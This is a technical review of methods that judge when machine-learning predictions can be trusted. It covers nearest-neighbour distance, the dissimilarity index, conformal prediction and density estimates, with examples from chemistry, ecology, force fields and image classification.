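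The drug-design company Variational AI, in its blog post *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, tested several algorithms on published measurements for 37 kinases, a family of proteins that are common drug targets. The algorithms ranged from copying the nearest molecule's value to the company's own deep network, and they predicted the concentration at which a compound halves the protein's activity. For all of them, error rose with Tanimoto distance to the nearest training molecule, from about threefold close to the training set to tenfold and then 26-fold farther out. The trend was similar when the company replaced the Morgan fingerprint with chain-based fingerprints or with other measures of unfamiliarity.

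Choosing a cut-off from this curve is harder. *QSAR-Guided Virtual Screening and Molecular Dynamics Reveal Olaparib as a Repurposing Lead* uses a Tanimoto similarity threshold of 0.40 (a distance of 0.6), which it describes as widely adopted. But Variational AI found that, for common kinase targets, the vast majority of drug-like compounds are farther than 0.6 from any tested molecule. A chemist who followed the rule would exclude almost all the compounds worth exploring, even though a 26-fold error can be small enough to tell a potent compound from an inactive one. *QSAR Models for Predicting Oral Bioavailability and Volume of Distribution* is more flexible. It averages the similarity to the three nearest training compounds and checks the precision of its predictions at a range of cut-offs.

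The blog post and the glutathione study both report binned error curves, so their evidence concerns averages and not single molecules.

### Photographs

Pixel distance behaves differently. Variational AI measured Euclidean distances between ImageNet photographs from two of the 1,000 classes, Persian cats and electric fans. The closest pairs shared an overall pattern of light and dark, whether they showed two cats, two fans or one of each. Distances within a class had the same distribution as distances between classes, even when the company kept only the closest match to each image.

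The company then tested ResNeXt, an image classifier with 80.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The log-probability ResNeXt assigned to an image's correct class was uncorrelated with the image's pixel distance to the nearest training image.

This test covers one network and was published in a blog post, which is weaker evidence than a reviewed study. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, because it argues in the same post that drug models should learn to extrapolate as image models do. Still, the result fits the smoothness argument, whose upper bound on error is too high to be useful if even the closest images often belong to different classes.

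Pixel distance can also change little under a shift that reduces accuracy. *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (2020) measured the average pixel distance from CIFAR-10 images to the closest training image. It rose only 15%, from 9.21 for the original images to 10.58 after the strongest of five levels of random noise. Noise that heavy typically causes a large drop in an ordinary network's accuracy. The study did find, however, that when a network received images from a class missing from its training set, it generally assigned them to the class of their nearest training image more often if that image was close.

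Pixel distance can still work well on some image datasets. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) reports 97.5% accuracy on MNIST for a classifier that copies the label of the training image closest in pixels. Unlike the subjects of most photographs, MNIST digits are centred, similar in size and on a plain background, so two images with similar pixels usually show the same digit.

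### Maps and the area of applicability

Ecologists train models on measurements from a limited number of sites and use the models to predict values across a whole map. A global map of soil nematodes, for example, includes predictions for central Africa, although none of its training data come from there.

To mark where such maps deserve trust, Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a nearest-neighbour distance that takes account of what the model uses. In a plain Euclidean distance, a variable the model ignores counts as much as one that drives its predictions. They considered measuring distance in a neural network's learned features, as Janet and colleagues had suggested, but wanted a method that also works for models without such features. Their solution scales each input variable and multiplies it by its importance to the model:

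weighted value of variable j = wⱼ × (value − training average) / standard deviation

The weight wⱼ is the increase in the model's error when one shuffles variable j at random. In one of their examples, the weights ran from 1.5 to 12, so a difference of one standard deviation in the most important variable counted eight times as much as in the least important. The dissimilarity index (DI) is then:

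DI = (distance to the nearest training point) / (average distance between pairs of training points)

If the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average pair of training points is 2.29 units apart, the DI is 1.07. A DI of 0 means the new point has the same predictor values as a training point, and a DI above 1 means the new point is farther from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

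The area of applicability is the set of locations whose dissimilarity index (DI) is below a threshold. Meyer and Pebesma chose the threshold so that the cross-validation error applies, on average, inside the area. For each training point, they computed the DI to the nearest training point outside its own fold (one of the groups held out in turn during cross-validation). Their 2020 threshold was the 95th percentile of these values. The software package *waywiser* (2023) implements the method with the threshold from their 2021 version, which is the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

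Meyer and Pebesma tested the idea on 972 simulated mapping tasks where they knew the true value everywhere in Europe. For each task, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 19 climate variables at 25 to 100 sites. With the 95th-percentile threshold, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average, while the error outside was considerably higher.

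In one task examined in more detail, the values to predict lay between 0 and 1, and the root-mean-square error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The correlation between the DI and the size of the error was 0.71 with importance weights and 0.62 without. The standard deviation across the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, had a different spatial pattern from the errors.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. In the simulations, the climate variables fully determined the outcome, so gaps in the training data caused most of the error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relation between distance and error where the predictors explain the outcome poorly, and they acknowledge that the weighting lacks a formal statistical justification. They also point out that taking the logarithm of a variable leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can greatly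 change the area of applicability.

A test on real data supports their caution. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) estimates trade at individual ports from satellite images. Over 60 random splits of the American ports into halves, the DI had an average rank correlation of 0.251 with the error on the held-out half, and the correlation was positive in 56 splits, so the relation is real but weak. The study then applied the model to 35 Russian ports. None had a DI above the largest in the American data, but 33 were in the top quarter of that range.

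The threshold also depends on the cross-validation method. In a second example, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, because almost every held-out point had a near-identical neighbour in the training set, and the corresponding area of applicability was small. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a considerably larger area. Both estimates were close to the true errors within their own areas, 0.024 and 0.043 respectively.

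Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, argue that a large gap between clusters of sites should count as new territory even when it lies inside the convex hull of the sites. They treat interpolation and extrapolation as the ends of a continuum. To place a mapping task on this continuum, they compare the distances from map locations to their nearest training site with the distances between neighbouring training sites. When the distances from map locations are much longer, random cross-validation tends to overstate the map's accuracy.

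Researchers now apply the DI to learned features as well. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests* (2026) used it to map where in the Carpathian Mountains a forest model might apply. Importance weights help less when a single coordinate responds to unrelated things. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) give the hypothetical case of a coordinate that responds to both water and trees, so that a lake looks close to the forests on which a tree-height model was trained. They tried splitting such coordinates into more specific ones before computing the DI, but say the result is not yet reliable enough for practical use.

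### Force fields

Machine-learning force fields predict the energy of a group of atoms, the force on each atom and the stress in the material. They learn from quantum-mechanical calculations but run much faster than them. In *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials*, Du, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested eleven force fields on 7,599 structures that mix many elements, and examined distance from the training data for nine of the eleven.

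The distance is based on hand-built descriptors called SOAP, which use 1,116 numbers to describe the arrangement and elements of the atoms within 4 ångströms of a given atom. Du and colleagues measured the distance from each atom's environment to the nearest training environment centred on the same element. They represented each structure by the 95th percentile of its atoms' distances, so a few unusual atoms could make the whole structure count as distant. They approximated each model's training set with one of three pools of public data.

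Force and stress errors rose with distance in every model. Depending on the model, the median force error in the farthest quarter of structures was 1.59 to 2.49 times that in the nearest quarter, and the median stress error was 2.32 to 3.94 times as high. Within each model, the rank correlation with distance was 0.34 to 0.50 for force error and 0.31 to 0.42 for stress error. The correlation was close to zero, between −0.12 and 0.11, for error in formation energy, which is the energy released or absorbed when the elements combine.

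The same distance, measured on the same structures, can therefore be informative about one of a model's outputs and useless for another. Du and colleagues suggest this is because forces and stresses depend on how energy changes as atoms move. A model can predict a structure's energy correctly but get those changes wrong.

Force error also varied widely among structures at similar distances from the training data, partly because this measure doesn't distinguish atoms that are unusually close together from atoms that are unusually far apart. Du and colleagues compared pairs of atoms that were closer together than is typical in the training data with pairs that were farther apart by the same amount. Force errors were 1.81 to 1.95 times as high for the closer pairs. Atoms repel each other steeply at short range, so a small error in their separation causes a large error in force.

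They also trained a separate model to predict the force error from chemical and geometric descriptors. A constant guess was off by 72 meV per ångström on average. The model was off by 42 when it used only measures of how tightly the atoms were packed, and by 29 with the full set of descriptors. Much of the variation in error is thus predictable from the structure. Unlike a distance score, however, the model had to be trained on measured errors for thousands of structures.

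### What the successes share

Distance worked where people had already built knowledge of the task into the representation. A fingerprint lists the fragments that chemists consider relevant to a molecule's behaviour. SOAP describes an atom's immediate surroundings, which largely determine the force on it, and distances were computed only between atoms of the same element. In the area of applicability, some of this knowledge comes from the trained model's importance weights.

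Expert-designed descriptors don't guarantee a useful distance. The Pistoia Alliance, an association of life-science companies, warns in *How should the applicability domain of the model be expressed?* that chemists often describe molecules with hundreds or thousands of features, of which only a small subset has predictive value. A distance computed over all of them can be mostly noise. The Alliance also notes that there is no consensus on which metric to use. Adamczyk and Staniszewski, whose library offers more than 30 molecular fingerprints, write that nobody can know in advance which one is best for a task.

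Before relying on a representation, a researcher can test whether near neighbours tend to have similar correct answers. One way is to copy the nearest neighbour's label, which gives 97.5% accuracy on MNIST. For molecules, researchers can plot differences in activity against differences in structure. Raw pixels fail this test for photographs, and experts have no ready list of measurements that would put two pictures of cats close together and a cat far from a fan, so researchers usually take the representation for photographs from a trained network.

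## Nearest-neighbour distance in a network's learned features

Researchers can compute nearest-neighbour distance from a network's learned features much as they do from hand-built descriptors. Because the features depend on the network, the same test image can be close to the training set for one classifier and far from it for another.

### The algorithm

1. Pass every training input through the trained network and store the activations of its last hidden layer, one vector per input.
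2. Normalise the vectors, for example by dividing each one by its length.
3. Pass the test input through the same network and treat its activations in the same way.
4. Search the stored vectors for the k closest to the test vector.
5. Report the Euclidean or cosine distance to the k-th closest vector, or the average distance to all k.

Normalising feature vectors to length 1 can change which training input is nearest. Suppose the test input has the features (3, 4) and two training inputs have (6, 8) and (4, 3). The Euclidean distances are 5 and 1.41, so (4, 3) is nearer. After normalising, the test input and the first training input both become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is 0. The second training input becomes (0.8, 0.6), at a distance of 0.28. For normalised vectors, Euclidean and cosine distance always rank neighbours in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance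 is twice the cosine distance.

The standard form for image classifiers comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022). The method divides each feature vector by its length, measures the distance to the k-th nearest training vector, and rejects the input if that distance is above a threshold. A typical threshold accepts 95% of inputs from the same source as the training data. The method is meant to detect inputs from a different source rather than classification errors. For example, an animal classifier trained on photographs might correctly name the dog in a pencil sketch, but a good detector would still reject the sketch.

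Most researchers use the last hidden layer because the network computes its answer from those activations, so two inputs with identical activations there get identical predictions. Earlier layers keep more detail about the input, including detail that has no effect on the answer. Some networks produce several vectors per input. A machine-learning force field, for example, produces one for each atom. Averaging them gives a single distance for the whole molecule but hides which atom is unusual.

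Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Scalable Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, computed error bars for force fields from nearest-neighbour distances, varying the number of neighbours, k, from 2 to 300. The error bars narrowed up to about ten neighbours and then stopped improving. Replacing Euclidean distance with the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, or with the largest single difference, barely changed them.

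The method needs no extra training, but it takes memory and search time. With 512 features per image and four bytes per number, the vectors for a million photographs take up about 2 gigabytes. To speed up the search, Hu and colleagues used a k-d tree, which divides the stored vectors into regions so that the search can skip many of them. On a dataset of small molecules, the search took 4.5 milliseconds per molecule with 64 features, 1.85 times as long as the network took to make its prediction from ready-made descriptors. With 8 features it took 0.03 milliseconds, about 1% of the prediction time.

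Searching a large training set is slow. With a million stored structures and 64 features, each search took 106 milliseconds, about 150 times as long as the prediction. Another network in the same study was trained on 134 million structures, and storing 264 features for each would take about 140 gigabytes. Hu and colleagues stored a random million of them and compressed the features to 155 numbers, but the search still took about seven times as long as the prediction. Sampling also makes the distances longer, because the true nearest neighbour is usually missing from the sample. If the intrinsic dimension is 20, the scaling law n^(−1/d) implies that keeping one example in 134 lengthens the typical nearest-neighbour distance by about 28%.

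### Metal complexes unlike the training set

Chemists were using a similar distance to predict the size of errors three years before Sun and colleagues' paper. Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019) studied metal complexes, in which other atoms or molecules surround a metal atom, in *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*. The metal's electrons can often take either a high-spin or a low-spin arrangement, and the energy difference between the two, called the spin-splitting energy, determines which is more stable.

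Janet and colleagues trained a network on the spin-splitting energies of 1,901 complexes, which they calculated with a quantum-mechanical method. The network received 155 hand-built descriptors of each complex and had three hidden layers of 200 units. Its average error on the training set was 1.5 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). They then chose 116 test complexes unlike the training set from a database of experimentally characterised structures. Some contained elements that the training set lacked, such as boron. The average error on the 116 complexes was 8.6 kcal/mol.

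The network's predicted energy was within 1.5 kcal/mol of the correct value for 24 of the complexes and within 5 kcal/mol for 61, but it was off by more than 20 kcal/mol for 12. If a distance score could separate the good predictions from the bad, a chemist could use the network on unfamiliar complexes and discard only the unreliable predictions.

Janet and colleagues compared Euclidean distance in the 155 descriptors with that in the 200 activations of the last hidden layer. With descriptor distance, they could keep the 64 closest complexes at an average error below 6 kcal/mol, but no stricter cut-off brought the error below 5. With distance in learned features, they could keep 76 complexes at an error below 6, and the error fell to 3 when they kept about 30. The results also depended less on the number of neighbours than with descriptor distance.

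Twelve extra complexes out of 116 is a modest gain. The more important difference is that stricter cut-offs on learned features continued to lower the error. However, these cut-offs come from complexes whose errors were already known, and a chemist with new complexes would have to choose one before knowing the errors.

The contrast was larger on QM9, a standard collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules. Janet and colleagues trained a network on 5% of the molecules to predict atomisation energy, the energy needed to break a molecule into separate atoms. Its average error on the remaining 127,000 was 6.8 kcal/mol. Error grew with distance in the learned features, whereas in descriptor space large errors were as common at short distances as at long ones.

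They also compared distance with the disagreement among an ensemble of ten networks, each trained on a different part of the data. The two had similar correlations with error, but distance was better at finding a small set of very reliable predictions. For an average error of 3.5 kcal/mol, a user could keep more than 4,200 molecules by distance, which is still only about 3% of the test set, and 74 by ensemble disagreement.

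Distance can also help researchers choose new training data. Janet and colleagues retrained the network after adding the ten metal complexes farthest from its training set, which lowered the average error from 8.6 to 7.1 kcal/mol. Dropping those ten from the test set without retraining lowered it to 7.7. Choosing the additions by ensemble disagreement lowered the error less than choosing them by distance.

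### Turning the distance into an error bar

A distance of 3 in learned features has no direct meaning in kcal/mol. To convert it, Janet and colleagues assumed that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, whose variance (the square of the standard deviation) depends on the distance d:

variance of the error = σ₁² + σ₂² × d

The constant part, σ₁², is the variance for an input whose features match those of a training example. The other part grows in proportion to the distance. Janet and colleagues chose the constant and the rate of growth that made the observed errors on about 20 of the test complexes most probable.

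For example, if σ₁² is 64 and σ₂² is 100, the standard deviation is 8 kcal/mol at a distance of 0, 12.8 at a distance of 1 and 23.7 at a distance of 5. It grows more slowly than the upper bound in the smoothness argument, which is proportional to distance.

If errors follow a bell curve and the standard deviations are correct, about 68% of errors are within one standard deviation and about 5% are beyond two. The table compares these percentages with the results on the 116 complexes. Dropout here means running one network many times with different units randomly switched off and using the spread of its predictions as the standard deviation.

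| Source of the error bar | Errors within one standard deviation | Errors beyond two |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal bell curve | 68% | 5% |
| Distance in learned features | 77% | 8% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 44% | 23% |
| Dropout | 37% | 34% |

The ensemble and dropout were overconfident. On QM9, distance again covered 77% of errors within one standard deviation and the ensemble 44%.

For one iron complex, the network predicted −34.7 kcal/mol against a reference value of −1.4, an error of 33.3. That error was nearly eight times the ensemble's standard deviation of 4.3, but just under twice the 17.2 estimated from distance. For a manganese complex with an error of 31.9, the distance-based standard deviation was also too small, at 9.4, but the ensemble and dropout gave even smaller values of 2.5 and 2.7.

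Part of the distance's advantage comes from its calibration. Janet and colleagues fitted the distance to errors on 20 of the unfamiliar complexes, but used the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions without rescaling it. Rescaling it on the same complexes would probably have improved the ensemble's coverage as well. The distance-based error bars correlated no more strongly with the size of the errors than those from the ensemble or dropout did.

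The error bars were also wide, ranging from about 8 to 24 kcal/mol, although more than half of the complexes had errors of 5 kcal/mol or less. A chemist who needs to know whether a prediction is accurate to within 2 kcal/mol would learn little from an error bar of 8 kcal/mol.

### Conformal prediction

Errors often don't follow a bell curve. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any uncertainty score into a range with a chosen probability of containing the correct answer. It needs a calibration set of inputs with known errors:

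1. Divide the size of each calibration error by that input's distance from the training data.
2. Sort these ratios and find the value q that the chosen share of them, such as 90%, does not exceed. The exact rule sets q slightly higher to allow for the limited size of the calibration set.
3. For a new input at distance d, report the prediction plus or minus q × d.

With nine calibration molecules and a target of 80%, the rule uses the eighth-smallest ratio. If that ratio is 6 kcal/mol per unit of distance, a molecule 0.5 units from the training data gets a range of ±3 kcal/mol, and one 2 units away gets ±12 kcal/mol.

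This has the same form as the smoothness bound, but q comes from measured errors and covers only the chosen share of inputs. Both give zero at a distance of zero, so an exact copy of a training input would get a range of zero width even if the network had fitted that example badly. The constant term in Janet and colleagues' formula avoids this problem.

Hu and colleagues compared six methods on QM9, using small ensembles of four networks:

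| Method | Coverage when 68% expected | Coverage when 95% expected |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 55% | 83% |
| Dropout | 50% | 77% |
| Bell curve, descriptor distance | 90% | 98% |
| Bell curve, learned-feature distance | 78% | 97% |
| Conformal, descriptor distance | 66% | 95% |
| Conformal, learned-feature distance | 65% | 95% |

The two conformal methods have almost the same coverage because conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any score. Even with a random number in place of the distance, the ranges would contain the correct answer about as often as the chosen confidence level requires. The quality of the distance affects the width of the ranges. At 68% confidence the widths were nearly the same, 43.5 meV for descriptors and 44.1 meV for learned features (1 kcal/mol is about 43 meV). At 99% they were 201.6 meV for descriptors and 147.0 meV for learned features. Learned features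 helped mainly with the largest errors, which were rarer at short distances in learned features than in descriptors.

The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. To test what happens otherwise, Hu and colleagues trained a network on the QM9 molecules without fluorine, calibrated it on similar molecules, and applied it to molecules containing fluorine. Ranges that should have contained the correct energy 90% of the time did so only 26% of the time.

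The fluorine molecules had an average distance of 13.85, compared with 3.78 for the others, so their ranges were on average about 3.7 times as wide. Their errors had grown by much more, so distance badly underestimated them. Still, a cut-off at the 90th percentile of the calibration distances clearly separated the unfamiliar fluorine molecules from the others in this test. Hu and colleagues caution that the cut-off may not work as well elsewhere and may be hard to choose in advance.

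### How well the distance ranks single predictions

Even perfect error bars rank individual errors poorly, because a prediction with a wide error bar can be nearly right by luck. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) drew random errors from normal distributions with known standard deviations. When the largest standard deviation was three times the smallest, which they consider realistic for chemical data, the rank correlation between standard deviation and error was 0.31. Janet and colleagues' error bars also cover a threefold range, from 8 to 24 kcal/mol. A rank correlation of about 0.3 can therefore be close to the best possible, so a low value doesn't by itself show that a score is bad.

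The correlation between distance and error can be stronger when a test set covers a wider range of distances. *Deep learning for dose-averaged linear energy transfer estimation* describes networks that estimate how densely protons deposit energy in a patient's tissue during radiotherapy. The rank correlation between distance in learned features and error was 0.08 to 0.30 within single groups of patients, and 0.52 to 0.81 with all the groups pooled, depending on the network. Much of the pooled correlation probably reflects differences between groups, such as the treatment technique. If so, distance would help a hospital decide whether a network suits its patients, but would be less useful for deciding which of those patients' results to check.

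Comparisons between methods have not found one that is clearly best. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* tested a range of uncertainty scores on predicting molecules' solubility and redox potential (their tendency to gain electrons). No score did consistently well on all four evaluation measures. Most did poorly on the two that concerned unfamiliar molecules, and the exceptions were density scores.

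A classifier can also predict error directly from the features, without computing a distance. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a small classifier to predict from a force field's internal features whether its error on a molecule would be above or below 1.64 kcal/mol. On 3.76 million new molecules, the classifier was right 71.6% of the time. Always answering "below" would have been right 60% of the time, and a rule based on the disagreement among four networks was right 57.6% of the time. The disagreement rule was at a disadvantage because it flagged half of the molecules as unreliable, while only 40% had errors above the threshold.

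Mehdi and colleagues did not test distance on the same molecules, so their result doesn't show whether the classifier predicts errors better than distance does. It shows that the features contain information about errors, but the classifier needs many examples with known errors to extract it. Computing distance requires only the training inputs, plus a few known errors if the user wants an error bar.

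### Features from a network trained for another purpose

Distance in learned features is easiest to justify when the network learned those features for the same task. *A hybrid framework for improving uncertainty quantification*, which concerns models of drug activity, describes the distance as meaningful when the network has extracted features relevant to the task. Many researchers instead take features from a large pretrained network and train a separate, simpler model on them.

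In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features*, Young, Van Nuland and colleagues (2026) predicted how many species of a type of root-dwelling fungus live in a patch of soil. A pretrained network turned a year of satellite images of each site into a vector, and a model made of many decision trees predicted the number of species from it. They used about 12,000 soil samples from Europe and Asia.

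The 10% of samples with the largest errors accounted for 39.7% of the total error. These samples were on average 0.83 standard deviations farther from their nearest training neighbours in the satellite features than the other samples were. Many were in the Arctic or in seasonal wetlands, where there was little training data.

Young and colleagues then asked how much of the total error a user could catch by flagging the tenth of samples that various scores ranked worst. Flagging a random tenth would catch 10% of the error on average, and a perfect score would catch 39.7%.

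| Score used to flag a tenth of the samples | Share of total error caught | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted number of species | 19.4% | 1.94 |
| Fewest other samples within 1 km | 16.7% | 1.67 |
| Farthest from training data in satellite features | 16.5% | 1.65 |
| Greatest distance to the nearest training sample | 16.0% | 1.60 |

Distance in satellite features predicted error clearly better than chance, but counting nearby samples on a map worked just as well. The best score used only the model's prediction, without comparing the sample to the training set. Errors tend to be larger where there are more species. In a related model that used only the satellite features, the average error was 6.7 species in the quarter of samples with the lowest predictions and 71.5 in the quarter with the highest. Distance from the training data doesn't account for this difference, so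 a sample with few species can be far from the training data and still have a small error.

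## Density of training data around a test point

Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far away the closest training example is, but not how many other examples are nearby. If a model is trained on the sale prices of 1,000 city flats and one remote farmhouse, a new farmhouse may be as close to its nearest training example as a new flat is, although only one similar sale supports its predicted price.

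A density score estimates the number of training examples per unit of volume around the test input. Young and colleagues used a simple density score, the count of soil samples within 1 km, to flag unreliable predictions of fungal diversity. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, argue that density avoids the problem of empty regions inside the convex hull of the training data.

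### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation places a small bump, called a kernel, on every training example and adds up the bumps. For n training examples x₁ to xₙ with p coordinates each, the estimate is:

density at x = [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h)] / (n × h^p)

K is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. One common shape is the Epanechnikov kernel, which in one dimension is K(u) = 0.75 × (1 − u²) for u between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Each bump is therefore highest at its training example and falls to zero one bandwidth away.

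For example, suppose four training examples lie at 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 on a line, and the bandwidth is 1. Test inputs at 0.6 and 5.1 are both 0.1 from their nearest training example. Three training examples are within one bandwidth of 0.6, where the density is 0.46. Only one is within one bandwidth of 5.1, where the density is 0.19. None is within one bandwidth of 7, so the density there is zero.

The result depends heavily on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 10, the density at 7 would be 71% of the density at 0.6, so the score would barely distinguish the two points. With a very small bandwidth, the density would be zero almost everywhere except at the training examples.

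### An applicability domain based on density

Schultz and colleagues used this estimator to decide when to trust models that predict properties of materials. They put all the input variables on a common scale, chose the bandwidth automatically from distances between neighbouring training examples, and converted the density into a dissimilarity between 0 and 1:

dissimilarity of x = 1 − (density at x) / (highest density at any training example)

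In the example above, the dissimilarity is 0.01 at 0.6, 0.60 at 5.1 and 1 at 7.

To test the score, they counted a prediction as trustworthy, or inside the domain, if its error was smaller than the typical error from always guessing the average. They trained four types of model on each of five datasets, four from materials science and one synthetic. They tested the models on random fifths of the data and also on whole clusters held out from training, so that many test points were unlike the training set.

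Filtering predictions by dissimilarity raised precision, the share of accepted predictions that are trustworthy, in all 20 combinations. Averaged over possible cut-offs, precision was 0.08 to 0.48 higher than without filtering. The gain was largest for data on how single atoms diffuse through metals and smaller for superconductors and steels.

Schultz and colleagues also report the F1 score at the best cut-off, which was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations. The F1 score can be high even when the cut-off rejects no predictions. For a random forest trained on superconductors, 62% of predictions were trustworthy, so accepting every prediction gives an F1 score of 0.77. In seven of the 20 combinations, the best cut-off accepted every prediction.

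The results looked much stronger for groups of predictions. Schultz and colleagues sorted the test points into ten bins by dissimilarity and compared each bin's error with the error from guessing the average. In 16 of the 20 combinations, one cut-off perfectly separated the good bins from the bad ones. The researchers acknowledge that the binning accounts for some of this, since they chose the cut-off that worked best on the same bins. Averaging also smooths out chance variation in single errors.

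The best cut-off for single predictions rounded to 1.00 in 18 of the 20 combinations. The rule accepted everything in seven cases, and in the others it mainly rejected test points with a density of zero. With the Epanechnikov kernel, the density is zero exactly when no training example lies within one bandwidth of the test point. A rule that rejects only those points is the same as a cut-off on nearest-neighbour distance, so these results don't show that density adds much to distance.

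Density estimates also become less accurate as the number of variables grows. On the diffusion data, the F1 score was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 variables than with larger sets of up to 1,000. Schultz and colleagues recommend reducing the variables to a modest number before estimating density. They tested only tables of numbers, but suggest the method might be extended to a network's learned features.

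The method is now part of a software package for materials research. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) describes models of 33 materials properties that use the method to label each new prediction as inside or outside the model's domain.

Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, used the method to search for materials with a very high or very low work function, the minimum energy needed to remove an electron from a surface. They trained a random forest on 58,332 surfaces and applied it to about 11 million new ones. They set the cut-off at a dissimilarity of 0.97, where the model's typical error reached half the standard deviation of the work function, a stricter standard than Schultz and colleagues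 used.

On surfaces with known answers, the cut-off correctly placed 84% of cases inside the domain and 9.4% outside it. The paper gives the total as 95.4%, but these figures add up to 93.4%. The cut-off accepted unreliable predictions in only 0.64% of cases. It accepted about 10.5 million of the 11 million new surfaces.

After further filtering, Meng and colleagues checked about 1,500 candidates with quantum-mechanical calculations and found 209 surfaces with a work function below 2 electronvolts (eV) and 227 above 6 eV. They didn't run these calculations on the surfaces that the density filter had rejected, so the number of good candidates it removed is unknown. It may have removed some of the most interesting ones, because every surface in the training data with a work function above 7 eV fell outside the domain.

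### Counting neighbours in a sphere

Another estimator fixes the number of neighbours instead of the width of the bumps. It draws a sphere around the test point that is just large enough to contain the k nearest training examples, and divides the number of examples by the sphere's volume:

density at x = (k − 1) / (M × V)

Here M is the size of the training set and V is the volume of the sphere. The formula uses k − 1 because the sphere's edge lies on a training example, and counting that example would make the estimate too high on average.

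Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples in two dimensions, k is 11, and the eleventh-nearest example is 0.1 units from the test point. The circle that reaches this example has an area of π × 0.1² = 0.0314, so the estimated density is (11 − 1) / (1,000 × 0.0314) = 0.32. If the eleventh-nearest example were 0.2 units away, the area would be four times as large and the density would be 0.08. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius would multiply the volume by 2¹⁰, so the density would fall by a factor of 1,024.

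Densities in many dimensions span an enormous range, so researchers usually work with the negative logarithm of the density, which is large where data are sparse. For a k-nearest-neighbour estimate with fixed k, the negative logarithm equals the dimension times the logarithm of the distance to the k-th neighbour, plus a constant, so it ranks test points in the same order as that distance. The rankings can differ only if k varies from point to point.

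Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, chose the k that gave the most accurate density estimate at each test point. A large k makes the estimate less noisy, but the sphere may extend into regions where the density is different. They also computed the volume from the intrinsic dimension of the training data, because using the number of coordinates would greatly exaggerate how much space the data fill.

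Zeni and colleagues studied force fields and first checked whether test atoms lie inside the convex hull of the training data. They described each atom's surroundings with hand-built descriptors, reduced these to the directions in which they vary most, and ran the check as a linear program. One dataset had 192,000 atomic environments from liquid water for training and 2,847 from 54 forms of ice for testing. Another covered six elements, and a third consisted of flat clusters of 13 gold atoms at five temperatures.

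Every test environment was inside the hull with two directions, but almost none were with 10 to 20, even for the gold clusters, whose structure barely changed between training and testing. For some of the elements, a noticeable share stayed inside, but those environments were exact copies of training environments.

Unlike the image classifiers that Bonnasse-Gahot tested, these force fields needed so many directions to reach their best accuracy that most test environments fell outside the convex hull of the training data. The hull test therefore did not separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

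Zeni and colleagues found that the average force error generally rose as the density of training data around the test environments fell. They tested this on six elements and on gold clusters, where they trained each model at one temperature and tested it at the other four. They grouped the test environments by negative log density and plotted the average force error in each group, leaving out groups with less than 1% of the data. Density also correlated well with the disagreement among several models trained on different parts of the data.

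The models were ridge regressions, which are linear models with a penalty on large weights, so the result may not carry over to neural networks that learn their own features. The curve relating density to error also changed with the material and the descriptors, so a user would need known errors for each new system to interpret the score. Like Schultz and colleagues' bins, these curves show averages over many atoms.

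### A Gaussian for each class

Kernel and neighbour estimates need the whole training set. For a classifier, it can be cheaper to assume that the learned features of each class follow a multidimensional bell curve, or Gaussian. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the standard version:

1. Pass the training inputs through the network and compute the average feature vector μ of each class.
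2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each feature varies around its class average and how the features vary together.
3. For a test input with features f, compute (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) for each class and keep the smallest value.

The logarithm of the nearest class's Gaussian density at a test point's feature vector f is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from f to that class, so a large distance means a low density.

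The covariance matrix corrects for features that vary by different amounts. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within a class. A test input 2 units from the class average along the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/2² = 1, which is unremarkable. An input 2 units away along the second feature has the same Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/0.5² = 16.

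Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by noting that if the features of each class follow Gaussians with a shared covariance, the best classifier has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary network. This doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian, because other distributions can lead to the same kind of classifier, and Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. In support, they found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network itself.

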